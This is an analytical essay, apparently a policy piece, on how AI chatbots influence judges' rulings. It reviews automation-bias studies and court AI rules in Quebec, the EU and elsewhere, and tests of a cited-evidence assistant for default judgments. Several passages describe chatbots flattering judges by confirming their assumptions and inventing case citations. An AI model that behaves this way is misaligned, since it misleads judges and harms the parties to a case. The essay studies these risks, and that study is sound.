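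Substantial psychological evidence supports this worry. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

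Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite both works as examples of fears that the court record should ease. They point to the lack of evidence for overreliance and to the declining influence of Virginia's sentencing tool.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the radiology experiment shows what professionals do when advice is wrong, while the court studies average over all advice, right and wrong. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in one case out of 20, and a judge who would have decided those cases correctly on her own follows it in half of them. The advice would then make 2.5% of her rulings wrong. A trial the size of Dane County's could easily miss an effect that small, even though the judge followed half of the wrong advice.

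Neither side has evidence that settles the matter for judges. Romeo and Conti looked for studies of automation bias or overreliance, so their review can't show how common the problem is. Nearly a third of the studies come from health care, and Romeo and Conti don't list courts among the other fields. Unlike a radiologist reading a scan, a judge also hears from opposing lawyers, who can point out that the software is wrong.

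Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's evidence of frequent overrides has a different limitation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow advice without consulting readily available evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing of such evidence. Frequent overrides suggest that judges do not generally have the strong form. They are much weaker evidence against the weak form, because judges may accept the remaining recommendations without checking the file.

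Their review also excludes tools for legal research and document generation, which are two of judges' main uses for chatbots. They acknowledge that the small effects may be due to the technology courts have used so far. Applying their conclusion to chatbots therefore requires the second premise, that risk scores and chatbot advice are alike.

### Where the resemblance breaks down

Chatbot advice differs from a risk score in at least six ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

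**Judges consult chatbots voluntarily**, which reduces the number of cases the advice can affect. But they are more likely to want help when they are unsure or short of time, which is when advice should have the most effect. Romeo and Conti report that people accept automated advice more readily when they are mentally overloaded and when its accuracy is hard to check.

**A chatbot's answer, unlike a risk score, can depend on how the judge asks the question.** In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel, himself a judge, warns that generative AI tends to confirm its user's assumptions, which can help a lawyer but make a judge a worse decision-maker. This tendency may lead a chatbot to change fewer outcomes than a score does, because advice that repeats the judge's own view leaves her ruling unchanged.

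**Chatbots advise on law and facts as well as risk.** A chatbot can summarize a long transcript, identify the legal test and assess whether a witness's account is consistent, so it can give the judge information she lacked, which a risk score seldom does. It can also change the outcome of a case without recommending one, for example by naming the wrong legal test.

**A chatbot can write the judge's explanation as well as suggest the outcome.** Written reasons often increase reliance on advice, and a judge who disagrees with a complete draft has to replace both its reasoning and its conclusion.

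**Courts don't log a chatbot's advice as an official recommendation.** In Dane County, both lawyers received the printout and could argue against it. When a judge consults a chatbot privately, the lawyers normally have nothing to contest, and researchers can't count how often she overrides its advice. The lack of scrutiny could increase the chatbot's influence. But a private answer gives a judge little political cover, because she can't say she followed the court's official advice.

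**A chatbot's advice may come before the judge has any view.** This can happen with risk scores too. The Dane County commissioner, for example, saw the printout before he decided. But a judge who sees a score of 4 still has to work out what to do, whereas a chatbot can do that for her by proposing a ruling.

### How many decisions could change?

A simple formula shows how these differences combine when the judge already has a view:

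$$\text{share of decisions changed} = c \times d \times s$$

Here $c$ is the share of cases in which the judge consults the chatbot about the outcome, $d$ is the share of those cases in which its advice differs from her own view, and $s$ is the share of the cases with differing advice in which she switches to the advice.

As a hypothetical example, suppose judges consult a chatbot about the outcome in 20% of cases, and its advice differs from their view in 25% of those. If they switch to its view in 10% of these disagreements, the chatbot changes 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.5% of all decisions. If they switch in 50%, it changes 2.5%. In a district that resolves 29,200 cases a year, the average in Mehmood and colleagues' Pakistani data, these rates would mean 146 and 730 changed decisions a year, respectively.

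In Dane County, the commissioner received advice in every case assigned a printout, so $c$ was 1. Without the printout he disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases, and seeing it removed a net 19% of those disagreements, which gives the 5.6-point shift. With a chatbot at $s$ = 0.50, judges would switch to its recommendation in half of their disagreements, more than twice the Dane County rate, yet in the illustration less than half as many decisions change. Even if judges switched every time, only 5% of decisions would change. A chatbot could therefore have a small average effect across a whole court and a very large effect in the cases where judges consult it.

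The true value of $c$ may be well below 20%, because substantive delegation made up about a fifth of Pakistani judges' prompts, not a fifth of their cases. A judge with targeted training sent a little over 200 prompts in 40 weeks. At the average rate of 115 decisions a month, she would have decided about 1,060 cases in that time. If each of her 40 or so delegating prompts concerned a different case, $c$ would be about 4%. With $d$ = 0.25 and $s$ = 0.50, the chatbot would change about 0.5% of her decisions. This calculation leaves out any use of ChatGPT and similar tools, which many of these judges had access to. $c$ could also rise as judges get used to better models.

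### When the judge has no view to change

The formula fails if the judge consults the chatbot before forming a view. She has no initial view for the advice to differ from, so $d$ and $s$ are undefined, and counting switches would show no change. But the chatbot may still have led her to a different decision from the one she would have reached by working through the file alone.

To include these cases, let $n$ be the share of consultations that begin without a view, and $g$ the share of those that end in a different ruling from the one she would have reached alone:

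$$\text{share of decisions changed} = c \times [(1 - n) \times d \times s + n \times g]$$

Suppose judges begin half of their consultations without a view, and the lower switch rate of 10% still applies to the other half. If a judge had studied the no-view cases without the chatbot, she would have disagreed with its answer in 25% of them. She accepts its answer in 80% of those because she has no position to defend, so $g$ = 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for the no-view cases. The chatbot now changes 2.25% of all decisions, or 657 a year in the same district, and 584 of these come from consultations that began without a view.

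These numbers are invented too, but there is reason to think this route matters. Disagreeing with a chatbot gives a judge a reason to check its answer, and a judge with no view of her own won't feel that disagreement.

Agudo and colleagues found that people were more likely to agree with an AI's rating if they saw it before making their own judgment, whether the rating was right or wrong. They asked 150 people in Spain to assess defendants' guilt in three cases, using witness statements and a rating from a supposed AI system. In the last case, the rating contradicted the statements, and 37% of participants who saw it first judged correctly, compared with 66% of those who judged before seeing it. In the other two cases, the rating was right, and 63% of those who saw it first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

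Of the 76 participants who saw the wrong advice before judging, only 15 endorsed it, while 26 changed it to the correct answer and 35 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A court that counted overrides would conclude that 80% had rejected the bad advice, although only 34% had reached the correct answer. Judging before seeing the advice didn't fully protect participants either. Of the 74 who did so, the number with the correct answer fell from 49 to 32 after they saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it.

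The participants were lay people and the supposed AI gave no reasons, so these percentages can't be applied to judges using chatbots. The distortion was also modest when the evidence was clearer, in a second experiment with 260 people that left out the ambiguous statements. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, both groups still leaned strongly towards innocence. People who saw the AI's judgement first rated the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 among those who made their own first.

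The older experiments on risk scores are a limited guide to how chatbots will affect judges. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked participants for a prediction before showing them the computer's, so their low switch rate applies only to people who already have a view. Dane County's trial compared final decisions, so it would have captured the tool's influence both before and after the commissioner formed a view, but the tool it tested left him to work out the decision himself.

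### Five predictions and what would refute them

If the forces that shaped judges' responses to risk scores also apply to chatbots, several patterns should appear in their rulings.

**Chatbots will change rulings most often in close cases.** To test this, researchers could give the same files to a panel of judges without AI, see where they split, and then give the files to other judges with a chatbot. The prediction is wrong if the chatbot changes rulings as often where the panel was nearly unanimous as where it was divided. Disagreement between judges is a better measure of closeness than predicted risk. In Albright's Kentucky data, people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors looked like easy cases, yet judges did not treat them all the same.

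**Official advice will influence judges more than private advice when a decision is risky for them.** If judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame, a chatbot recommendation that the court endorses and puts in the file should have more effect than the same words in a private chat. The difference should be greatest when a mistake could make the news, as when a judge releases someone accused of violence. An experiment could randomly vary whether the recommendation goes on the record. If judges respond equally to recorded and private advice, or if recording it matters as much in shoplifting cases as in assault cases, protection from blame is not the explanation.

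**Judges will follow the same advice unevenly across groups of defendants.** In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term selective adherence for people adopting algorithmic advice when it matches a stereotype. In one of their experiments, described by Romeo and Conti, participants were more inclined to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than that of a Dutch teacher with a similar score. Researchers could test this with judges by changing only the defendant's name and keeping the advice fixed, since a chatbot answering freely might change its advice with the name. If judges switched towards harsh advice equally often for each group, and did the same for lenient advice, that would count against the prediction.

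**A minority of judges will account for most of the changed rulings.** This is likely if only because some judges will ask about outcomes far more often than others, as they did in Pakistan. The prediction is also that judges will differ in how readily they change a ruling once they have asked. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those with very little knowledge tended to avoid it, and those with extensive knowledge were the most balanced. The prediction fails if a trial with many cases per judge finds that switch rates vary between judges no more than chance would produce.

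**A full draft will have more influence than a bare recommendation.** To test this, researchers could propose the same outcome to two groups of judges before they decide, in a single sentence to one group and in a finished order to the other. If both groups adopt the outcome equally often, the draft adds nothing to the chatbot's influence on who wins. It could still affect the law, because later courts and lawyers read the reasons as well as the result, so the researchers would also need to compare the grounds each judge gave with those in the draft. The share of AI-written text in an opinion doesn't measure either effect, since a judge may have decided everything herself and used the chatbot only to write it up.

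## When is a judge who takes AI advice still responsible for the decision?

A judge who takes a chatbot's advice is still responsible for her decision if she has her own reasons and can state them, can check the advice, could decide otherwise without unacceptable consequences, and is accountable for the result. Her signature guarantees only that she is accountable. Court rules on AI deal mostly with signatures and errors, and the few meant to limit AI's influence on judges are very hard to enforce.

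Influence alone doesn't make a judge less responsible. Lawyers try to influence judges every day, and a judge who changes her mind because of a good brief is doing her job.

Suppose a chatbot recommends detaining the man charged with burglary, who has a warehouse job and one missed court date, and the judge orders it. Under the conditions, her reasons need not be original, but she should be able to tell him why he is going to jail without reading from the chatbot's text. She should also know what would have changed her mind. If she can't say whether a good excuse for the missed date would have mattered, she doesn't yet have reasons of her own.

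To check the advice, the judge needs the file, time to read it, and enough knowledge to notice a mistake. She can easily confirm the date of the missed hearing, but she can't confirm a claim that men in the defendant's position often flee unless the chatbot points her to data.

A judge's ability to decide otherwise depends on her workload as well as her legal powers. Suppose a court gives her 20 AI-drafted orders a day. Checking one against the case file takes 10 minutes, and replacing one takes another 50. In a seven-hour day, she spends 200 minutes checking the drafts and has time to replace four. With 35 drafts, checking takes 350 minutes and she can replace only one. She is legally free to reject all 35, but if she disagrees with more than one, she has to work late, postpone cases or sign an order she doubts.

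American law shields judges from damages suits over their rulings, so they answer for their decisions by giving public reasons and by facing reversal on appeal or, in serious cases, discipline.

Judges often fail to meet these conditions even when they use no software. Dane County's commissioner had three to seven minutes per defendant, which was too little time to check much of a file. A chatbot that found the right page for him might have helped him come closer to meeting the conditions, but one that wrote the order for him might have made him less likely to meet them.

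### Three ways to use a chatbot

Suppose the judge reads a complete AI draft and agrees with it. Her agreement may be genuine, because people can recognize a good argument they didn't think of. But she can't tell from the draft what it leaves out. If the file contains a letter from the man's employer and the draft omits it, the reasoning may still look flawless. She meets the conditions if she has read the file herself and can state the best point for the losing side. If she has read only the draft, she hasn't checked its argument against the facts of the case. Agudo and colleagues found that people were more likely to agree with an AI's rating when they saw it before judging, so her agreement is weaker evidence than if she had reached the same view on her own.

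A judge who decides first and has the AI write the reasons is clearly responsible for the outcome. Whether the reasons are hers depends on what she typed. If she listed her grounds and checked that the text contains those and no others, the chatbot worked much like a typist. If she typed only "write an order denying bail", the chatbot supplied grounds that she may never have considered. If she hadn't considered them, an appeal court would review reasons that played no part in the decision.

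Judges sometimes find, halfway through explaining a ruling, that they can't justify it. A judge who has a language model write the explanation would also lose this check, because the model can write a fluent justification for either outcome.

American law is fairly tolerant of judges who adopt reasoning written by someone else. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge announced his decision in a short memorandum and asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the findings. The US Supreme Court criticized judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that even copied findings are the court's own. The losing side in that case had a chance to object to the draft, which neither side has when a judge privately uses a chatbot to write the findings.

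The judge who asks only for counterarguments has the best claim to being responsible for her decision, because she starts with her own reasons and tests them. This holds even though asking for counterarguments may change her ruling more than the previous use would. A sycophantic chatbot could still mislead her by offering weak objections that make her view look stronger than it is.

A good counterargument from the AI raises a different problem if neither lawyer made it. *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, published by Texas Bar Practice, warns that judges who take advice from AI may rely on outside influences that the parties have had no chance to rebut. The judge can solve this by asking both lawyers to respond to the argument before she rules.

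### Law clerks already write drafts

Law clerks, often recent graduates who work for a judge for a year or two, draft many of the opinions that American judges sign. If a judge is responsible for a ruling her clerk wrote, she is probably also responsible for one a chatbot wrote.

Clerks influence outcomes as well as wording. In *Legal Rasputins?* (2019), Bonica, Chilton and colleagues compared the votes of US Supreme Court justices with their clerks' politics, which they inferred from the clerks' political donations. The clerks had a modest effect on votes overall and a substantial one in close or high-profile cases. The researchers think the clerks persuaded the justices rather than deciding for them. Few people would conclude that the justices weren't responsible for those votes.

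A court can choose a chatbot more carefully than a judge chooses her clerks, by testing it on a thousand old cases before anyone relies on it. The fact that a judge chooses her clerks is a stronger objection when she uses whatever free chatbot is at hand, because its maker can change the model without telling her. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) sees a threat to judicial independence in such use, because a judge must decide free of anyone else's influence and even an AI system's designers can't fully see how it reasons.

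Judges also supervise their clerks. Over a year, a judge learns that one clerk is careless with dates and another overstates precedents. She can also learn which errors a chatbot tends to make, though an update may change them. Unlike a chatbot, a clerk risks his career if he invents a case.

The most convincing difference between a clerk and a chatbot is that a judge can question the clerk about his work. She can ask which cases he read and which he skipped, and he can answer from memory. When she asks a chatbot why it recommended detention, it generates new text that may be plausible without describing what produced the recommendation. The clerk's advantage has limits, since he may not want to contradict the judge who will write his references.

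Finally, clerks differ between chambers, so one clerk's bad habit affects one judge's cases, while a flaw in a popular model can affect many courts at once. Court systems therefore have good reason to be careful about adopting one model everywhere, but a judge is just as responsible for her decision when other judges get the same advice.

These replies justify more caution with chatbots than with clerks. But a judge who signs a clerk's draft unread, or without looking at the file, fails the same conditions. Worry about delegation also predates chatbots. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024) cite a 2019 statement about it from New York's commission on judicial conduct.

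A clerk's draft may also contain chatbot output, as did the faulty orders that two American federal judges withdrew in 2025. Court rules often don't cover clerks' use of generative AI. When Canadian Lawyer surveyed Canada's courts, only three reported having rules on it.

### Oversight that people can't carry out

Ben Green, who ran some of the experiments on pretrial risk scores with Chen, argues that requiring a human to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that let a government use an algorithm on condition that a person can review or override it. But the evidence suggests that people are bad at judging an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases. The overseer therefore doesn't correct the tool's faults, but her presence makes it look safe enough to adopt,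 and the agency and the vendor can blame her if something goes wrong.

The research on overrides supports Green's argument when judges are predicting behaviour. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 90% of judges did worse by overriding the risk score. The argument is weaker for legal research, because a judge can look up a case and read it. But a chatbot can put predictions and legal citations in the same paragraph, and a judge who finds that every citation is correct may then trust the predictions too much.

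Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it to democratic review and approval, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Brazil has moved partway toward this. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article that shares its name with Pakistan's chatbot, describes national rules that sort courts' AI systems by risk and ban some uses outright, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits. Rules like these can stop a court from adopting a bad system, but they do much less about a judge who opens a commercial chatbot on her own phone, because no institution decided to adopt it.

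In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents in automated systems and how the press assigned blame for them. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish applies it to cases where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude lost control. Much of the coverage blamed the pilots, although automation had helped create both the emergency and their lack of practice.

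Most judges who use chatbots today have far more control than those pilots did, because they can close the chatbot and read the file themselves. It is fair to hold these judges fully responsible. The comparison fits better if a court supplies the tool, raises the number of cases it expects a judge to finish, and then tells her she is responsible for every error. The judge with 35 drafts a day would be in that position, because she would be responsible for all of them but have time to reject only one.

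### Warnings and high-risk systems

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Loomis* decision of 2016 allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing, provided that the report containing the scores also contained written warnings. The warnings cover five points:

- The maker keeps the method of calculation secret.
- The scores rely on data about groups, so they can't identify which individuals will reoffend.
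- Some studies have raised questions about racial disparities.
- Nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The developers built it for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

The court also ruled that a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must state other factors that independently support the sentence. These rules come close to regulating the score's influence on the judge, but she can meet the second requirement even if the score changed her decision. Suppose she would have imposed five years without the score and imposes six with it. The crime and the criminal record may be serious enough to support six years on their own. A defence lawyer can check that the warnings are in the report and that the judge named other factors, but not whether she would have chosen the same sentence without the score.

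The European Union also relies partly on warnings. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. The duties attached to this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) interpret the category but are not binding. In the examples on the Commission's page *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a system is high-risk if it drafts judgments, or if it analyses the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply to them. A program that proofreads a judge's finished text is exempt, as is one that compares her draft with the file and lists factual questions she hasn't addressed,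 as long as it doesn't suggest the answers.

A vendor can't avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. But classification depends on a system's intended use, so it is less clear whether the category applies when a judge asks a general chatbot, not designed for courts, about a case.

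Article 14 of the Act, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act therefore addresses influence by requiring that overseers can stay aware of the bias, but it doesn't require that they be free of it. A judge can understand automation bias and still accept a draft without opening the file. She may also be free to reverse the output but have no time to do so.

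Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify two further weaknesses. The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although some of its causes lie in the workplace and the individual, which the provider doesn't control. It is also hard to prove that the bias occurred, because that requires knowing what the right decision would have been. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise concludes that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective.

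### Rules on who decides

Other courts have tried to ensure that judges still make the decision themselves. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judgment on an autistic child's health coverage in which the judge had quoted ChatGPT's answers to legal questions. It found no breach of due process because it concluded that he had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot. It held that AI must not replace a judge's reasoning and that judges who use it must disclose this and check the output. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines.

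The timing of the advice matters, because advice that arrives after a final decision can't have shaped it. But the timing is hard to verify, since a judgment can present the judge's own reasoning before ChatGPT's answers even if he consulted ChatGPT first. The court was also able to examine his use of ChatGPT only because he had disclosed it. A judge who hadn't disclosed it would have broken the disclosure rule and probably escaped review.

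In *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* (2025), Pakistan's Supreme Court discussed JudgeGPT and accepted AI as an aid to research and drafting, but not as a substitute for a judge's own reasoning. It recommended that national judicial bodies write guidelines. The court's principle would bar a judge from simply adopting JudgeGPT's answer to the prompt that asked what the fate of a case should be. It is less clear whether the principle also bars a judge from asking that question, reading the answer and then deciding the case.

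The American federal courts leave a similar gap. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarized their interim guidance of 31 July 2025 in a letter to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends that users independently verify all AI output. It states that judges are accountable for work done with AI, but suggests only that they consider whether to disclose its use. A judge who gets a recommendation from AI, checks the citations and adopts the result could reasonably believe she has delegated nothing. The letter describes the guidance as "suggestions" and mentions no system for checking whether judges follow them.

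Some rules have more force but don't necessarily cover more. New York's policy applies to every judge and employee of the state court system, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. California's 2025 model policy covers all court staff, but the California Courts' presentation *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) shows that it applies to judges only outside their adjudicative role, so it doesn't cover advice on a ruling. Council of Europe guidelines say that the output of generative AI is never binding. This protects a judge's legal power to disagree, but a judge who adopts every recommendation would also comply.

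### Quebec's line between describing and judging

Quebec's courts have tried hardest to limit AI's influence on judges' decisions. After a newspaper reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision cited cases that didn't exist, the province's chief judges signed common guidelines on 31 August. Under these guidelines (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*), judges should not use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, weigh evidence, determine the outcome or write any of the reasons. They should also avoid any use that determines the outcome, even if that wasn't the purpose.

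Quebec's court guidelines allow judges to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, except draft judgments. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), a CFJC Today news report, omits this exception. A judge in Quebec may ask a chatbot to polish a speech but not a ruling, while the European Commission's examples exempt a program that polishes rulings. The guidelines also tell judges not to give AI tools their draft judgments or notes on current cases, which also protects confidentiality.

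Under the guidelines, an AI tool may help to produce a purely descriptive summary of testimony, reporting who said what and in which order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is hard to maintain because a one-page summary of five hours of testimony leaves most of it out, and choosing what to keep requires some idea of what matters. The judge must verify the summary against her notes, the recording or the transcript. This will catch a false statement, but she will find an omission only if she goes through the testimony again.

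Quebec's guidelines also exclude uses of AI that may leave a judge fully responsible for the decision. Under them, asking for counterarguments counts as legal reasoning, so a judge should not do it even after forming her own view and even if she puts any new argument to the lawyers. Dmitry Shniger, a lawyer, makes a related criticism in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), that the guidelines list prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly.

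An annex comes closer to the conditions for responsibility. The judge uses it to check whether she formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its text as the starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier work. That record could later show whether her view had changed. But the annex is an optional checklist with no legal force, and the main guidelines are only recommendations, as the courts' press release confirms (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026).

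### Could anyone detect a breach?

Breaches of these rules are usually discovered because of an error. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after discovering that the trial judge's order relied on fake cases, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Québec set aside a labour arbitrator's award that relied on references that didn't exist.

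Lawyers describe the Quebec ruling differently. In the law firm BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), the main problem is that the invented references were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, attributes the result to the use of AI in writing the reasons, and adds that the court considered AI's rigid logic a poor fit for decisions that call for discretion. If an arbitrator used AI to write an award with accurate citations, the award might stand under BLG's reading and be set aside under Blake's. As models invent fewer cases, though, courts will lose their most common clue that anyone used AI.

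A court that supplies the AI tool can see more of how its judges use it. The Superior Court of Québec ran a pilot under its *Artificial intelligence governance framework*, which excluded automating legal reasoning. Its *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026) reports 479 sessions with the most popular tool, a writing assistant. The session count shows that judges used the assistant but not what they asked it. JudgeGPT's stored prompts also show what judges asked, including requests for outcomes. Even a full log can't show what a judge would have decided without the AI's answer, and it omits anything she types into a private account.

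Reading a judge's chatbot logs could expose deliberations, which judges keep secret so that nobody can pressure them while they are deciding. Quebec's guidelines apply that secrecy to any use of generative AI. A court that wanted to check how its judges use chatbots would have to decide who may read the prompts and whether anyone may read them before the case is over.

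## Which designs keep the judgment with the judge?

The best-supported design asks AI a narrow factual question and links its answer to the supporting page of the file. In a test with law students, this made reviews of debt cases faster and more accurate. Asking people to decide before they see advice can make them follow wrong advice less often, but it doesn't reliably make their decisions more accurate overall. Researchers have done little testing of two other designs, one in which AI only criticizes a judge's reasoning and one that records her view before she sees the advice. Most participants in these experiments were students, online volunteers or doctors, and none were sitting judges.

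### Narrow checks with citations to the file

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default judgment. No opposing lawyer points out mistakes in the plaintiff's request, so court staff have to find them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this review that Stanford researchers built with judges and attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's staff review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Its attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

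The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. In 4% of them, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the debt was too old or essential evidence was missing. In 10%, it should have awarded less money, and in 32%, it should have required the company to correct its papers first. These findings were the majority view of three trained law students, who spent an average of 14 minutes on each case.

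The tool, called the Default Assistant, checks seven requirements:

- The company requests no more than it claimed in its original complaint.
- The complaint includes a contract or account statement that shows the defendant agreed to the debt.
- Someone with personal knowledge of the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- Evidence supports the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt.
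- Evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it.
- Evidence supports the debtor's last known address.
- Evidence traces each sale of the debt after the write-off.

For each requirement, a search program retrieves the most relevant pages, and the language model GPT-4.1 copies the quotations and tables it needs. Ordinary software checks each one against the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a short explanation, and each quotation links to the highlighted passage. The tool therefore can't cite a passage that doesn't exist, but it can still misread a real one or miss a page that contradicts it.

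Worledge and colleagues tested the tool on 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student had up to ten minutes to review each case. The researchers chose at random who had the tool, and everyone worked from the same list of requirements. Students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (about 94% against 88%) and 25.9% faster (about 37 seconds against 49). Over seven requirements, that saves about a minute and a half per case.

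The gains were largest where reviewers had to search many pages for one fact. Errors fell by 62% for the write-off balance and by 47% for the last payment date. Reviewers were barely more accurate at checking whether the amount requested matched the complaint (91%, up from 90%).

Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases. The students with the tool also caught more excessive claims, 17 of 18 compared with 11 of 18. For defects serious enough to rule out judgment, the groups differed by one case, 9 of 11 compared with 8 of 11. The analysis covers 204 reviews in each group, about half as many as 66 students in total would produce with 12 cases each, and Worledge and colleagues don't explain why.

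### When the Default Assistant was wrong

The tool gave a wrong recommendation between 2% and 13% of the time, depending on the requirement. Based on the published accuracy rates, roughly 100 of about 1,400 recommendations were wrong. Students who saw these wrong recommendations rejected most of them, but students without the tool answered more of the same questions correctly. The gap was small for any one requirement but appeared across requirements, so the citations may have reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

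The tool still helped on balance because its right recommendations far outnumbered its wrong ones. The students who used it were also about 1 percentage point more accurate, on average, than the tool alone. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that they weren't accepting every answer.

The analysis counts all wrong recommendations together, although a wrong "Satisfied" is more dangerous than a wrong "Not Satisfied", which sends the reviewer to look for evidence. A wrong "Satisfied" comes with a genuine quotation and gives her a reason to move on, and the debtor isn't in court to object. A court would need to know how often reviewers catch wrong "Satisfied" recommendations.

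The students were new to the work and used the tool in a single four-hour session. An attorney who has seen it give the right answer 500 times may stop opening the citations. But real attorneys have four minutes per case instead of the students' ten, so they may gain more from a tool that finds the right page. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court that could show which effect is stronger.

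This design works best for questions that documents can answer. In a bail case, the AI could check whether the defendant missed a hearing and cite the record. The file cannot settle whether he should go to jail, so the judge still makes that decision, which is an advantage of the design.

### Highlighting and summaries

An even simpler design marks the important passages and offers no answer. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints to read with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. The students had to find particular text in each complaint and assess the complaint's quality.

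Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30%, with no measurable loss of quality. The summary alone had no effect. Students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone, perhaps because the summary was one more thing to read.

The choice of which words to highlight also seems to matter. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test by Norkute and co-authors, in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries against the original complaints. The time per complaint fell from 148 seconds to 83 when the highlighting marked the words that had most influenced the model, but highlighting words that also appeared in the summary saved no time.

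With a highlighted document, the reader still works from the source, which makes it easier for her to form her own view. But highlighting can still influence her by drawing her attention away from passages the program didn't mark. The task also favoured highlighting, since the students had to find specific passages. In addition, a one-sentence summary is much shorter than the memos judges now request from chatbots.

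Links to the source don't guarantee better understanding either. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a reading tool that links each AI explanation to a passage in a court judgment. Sixteen Chinese readers without legal training finished tasks faster with the tool than with an ordinary PDF and felt they understood the decision better. Their comprehension scores did not reliably differ, though a test with 16 people could easily miss a moderate improvement.

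### AI at the start or at the end

In a test by four law professors at the University of Minnesota, using AI early in a legal task strengthened people's own reasoning later, although the professors had expected it to weaken that reasoning.

About 100 upper-level students took part, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* (2026). Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes their four tasks. They first had 75 minutes to combine five sources on an unfamiliar rule into a memo, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them then worked without AI, spending ten minutes on multiple-choice questions without notes and 60 minutes on a second memo that applied the rule to a client's problem. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone had AI.

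The early users wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, and they finished them sooner. Their second memos, written without AI, were also better. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage on the second memo disappears when the analysis accounts for the quality of the first. He concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over.

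Another explanation is that these students had better notes. They could consult their first memo while writing the second, so a clearer summary of the rule could have helped even a student who understood it no better. Either way, the result is reassuring for a judge who uses AI to learn an unfamiliar area of law and then decides alone. The instructions probably helped too, since the researchers told the early group to read the sources and check the AI's account against them.

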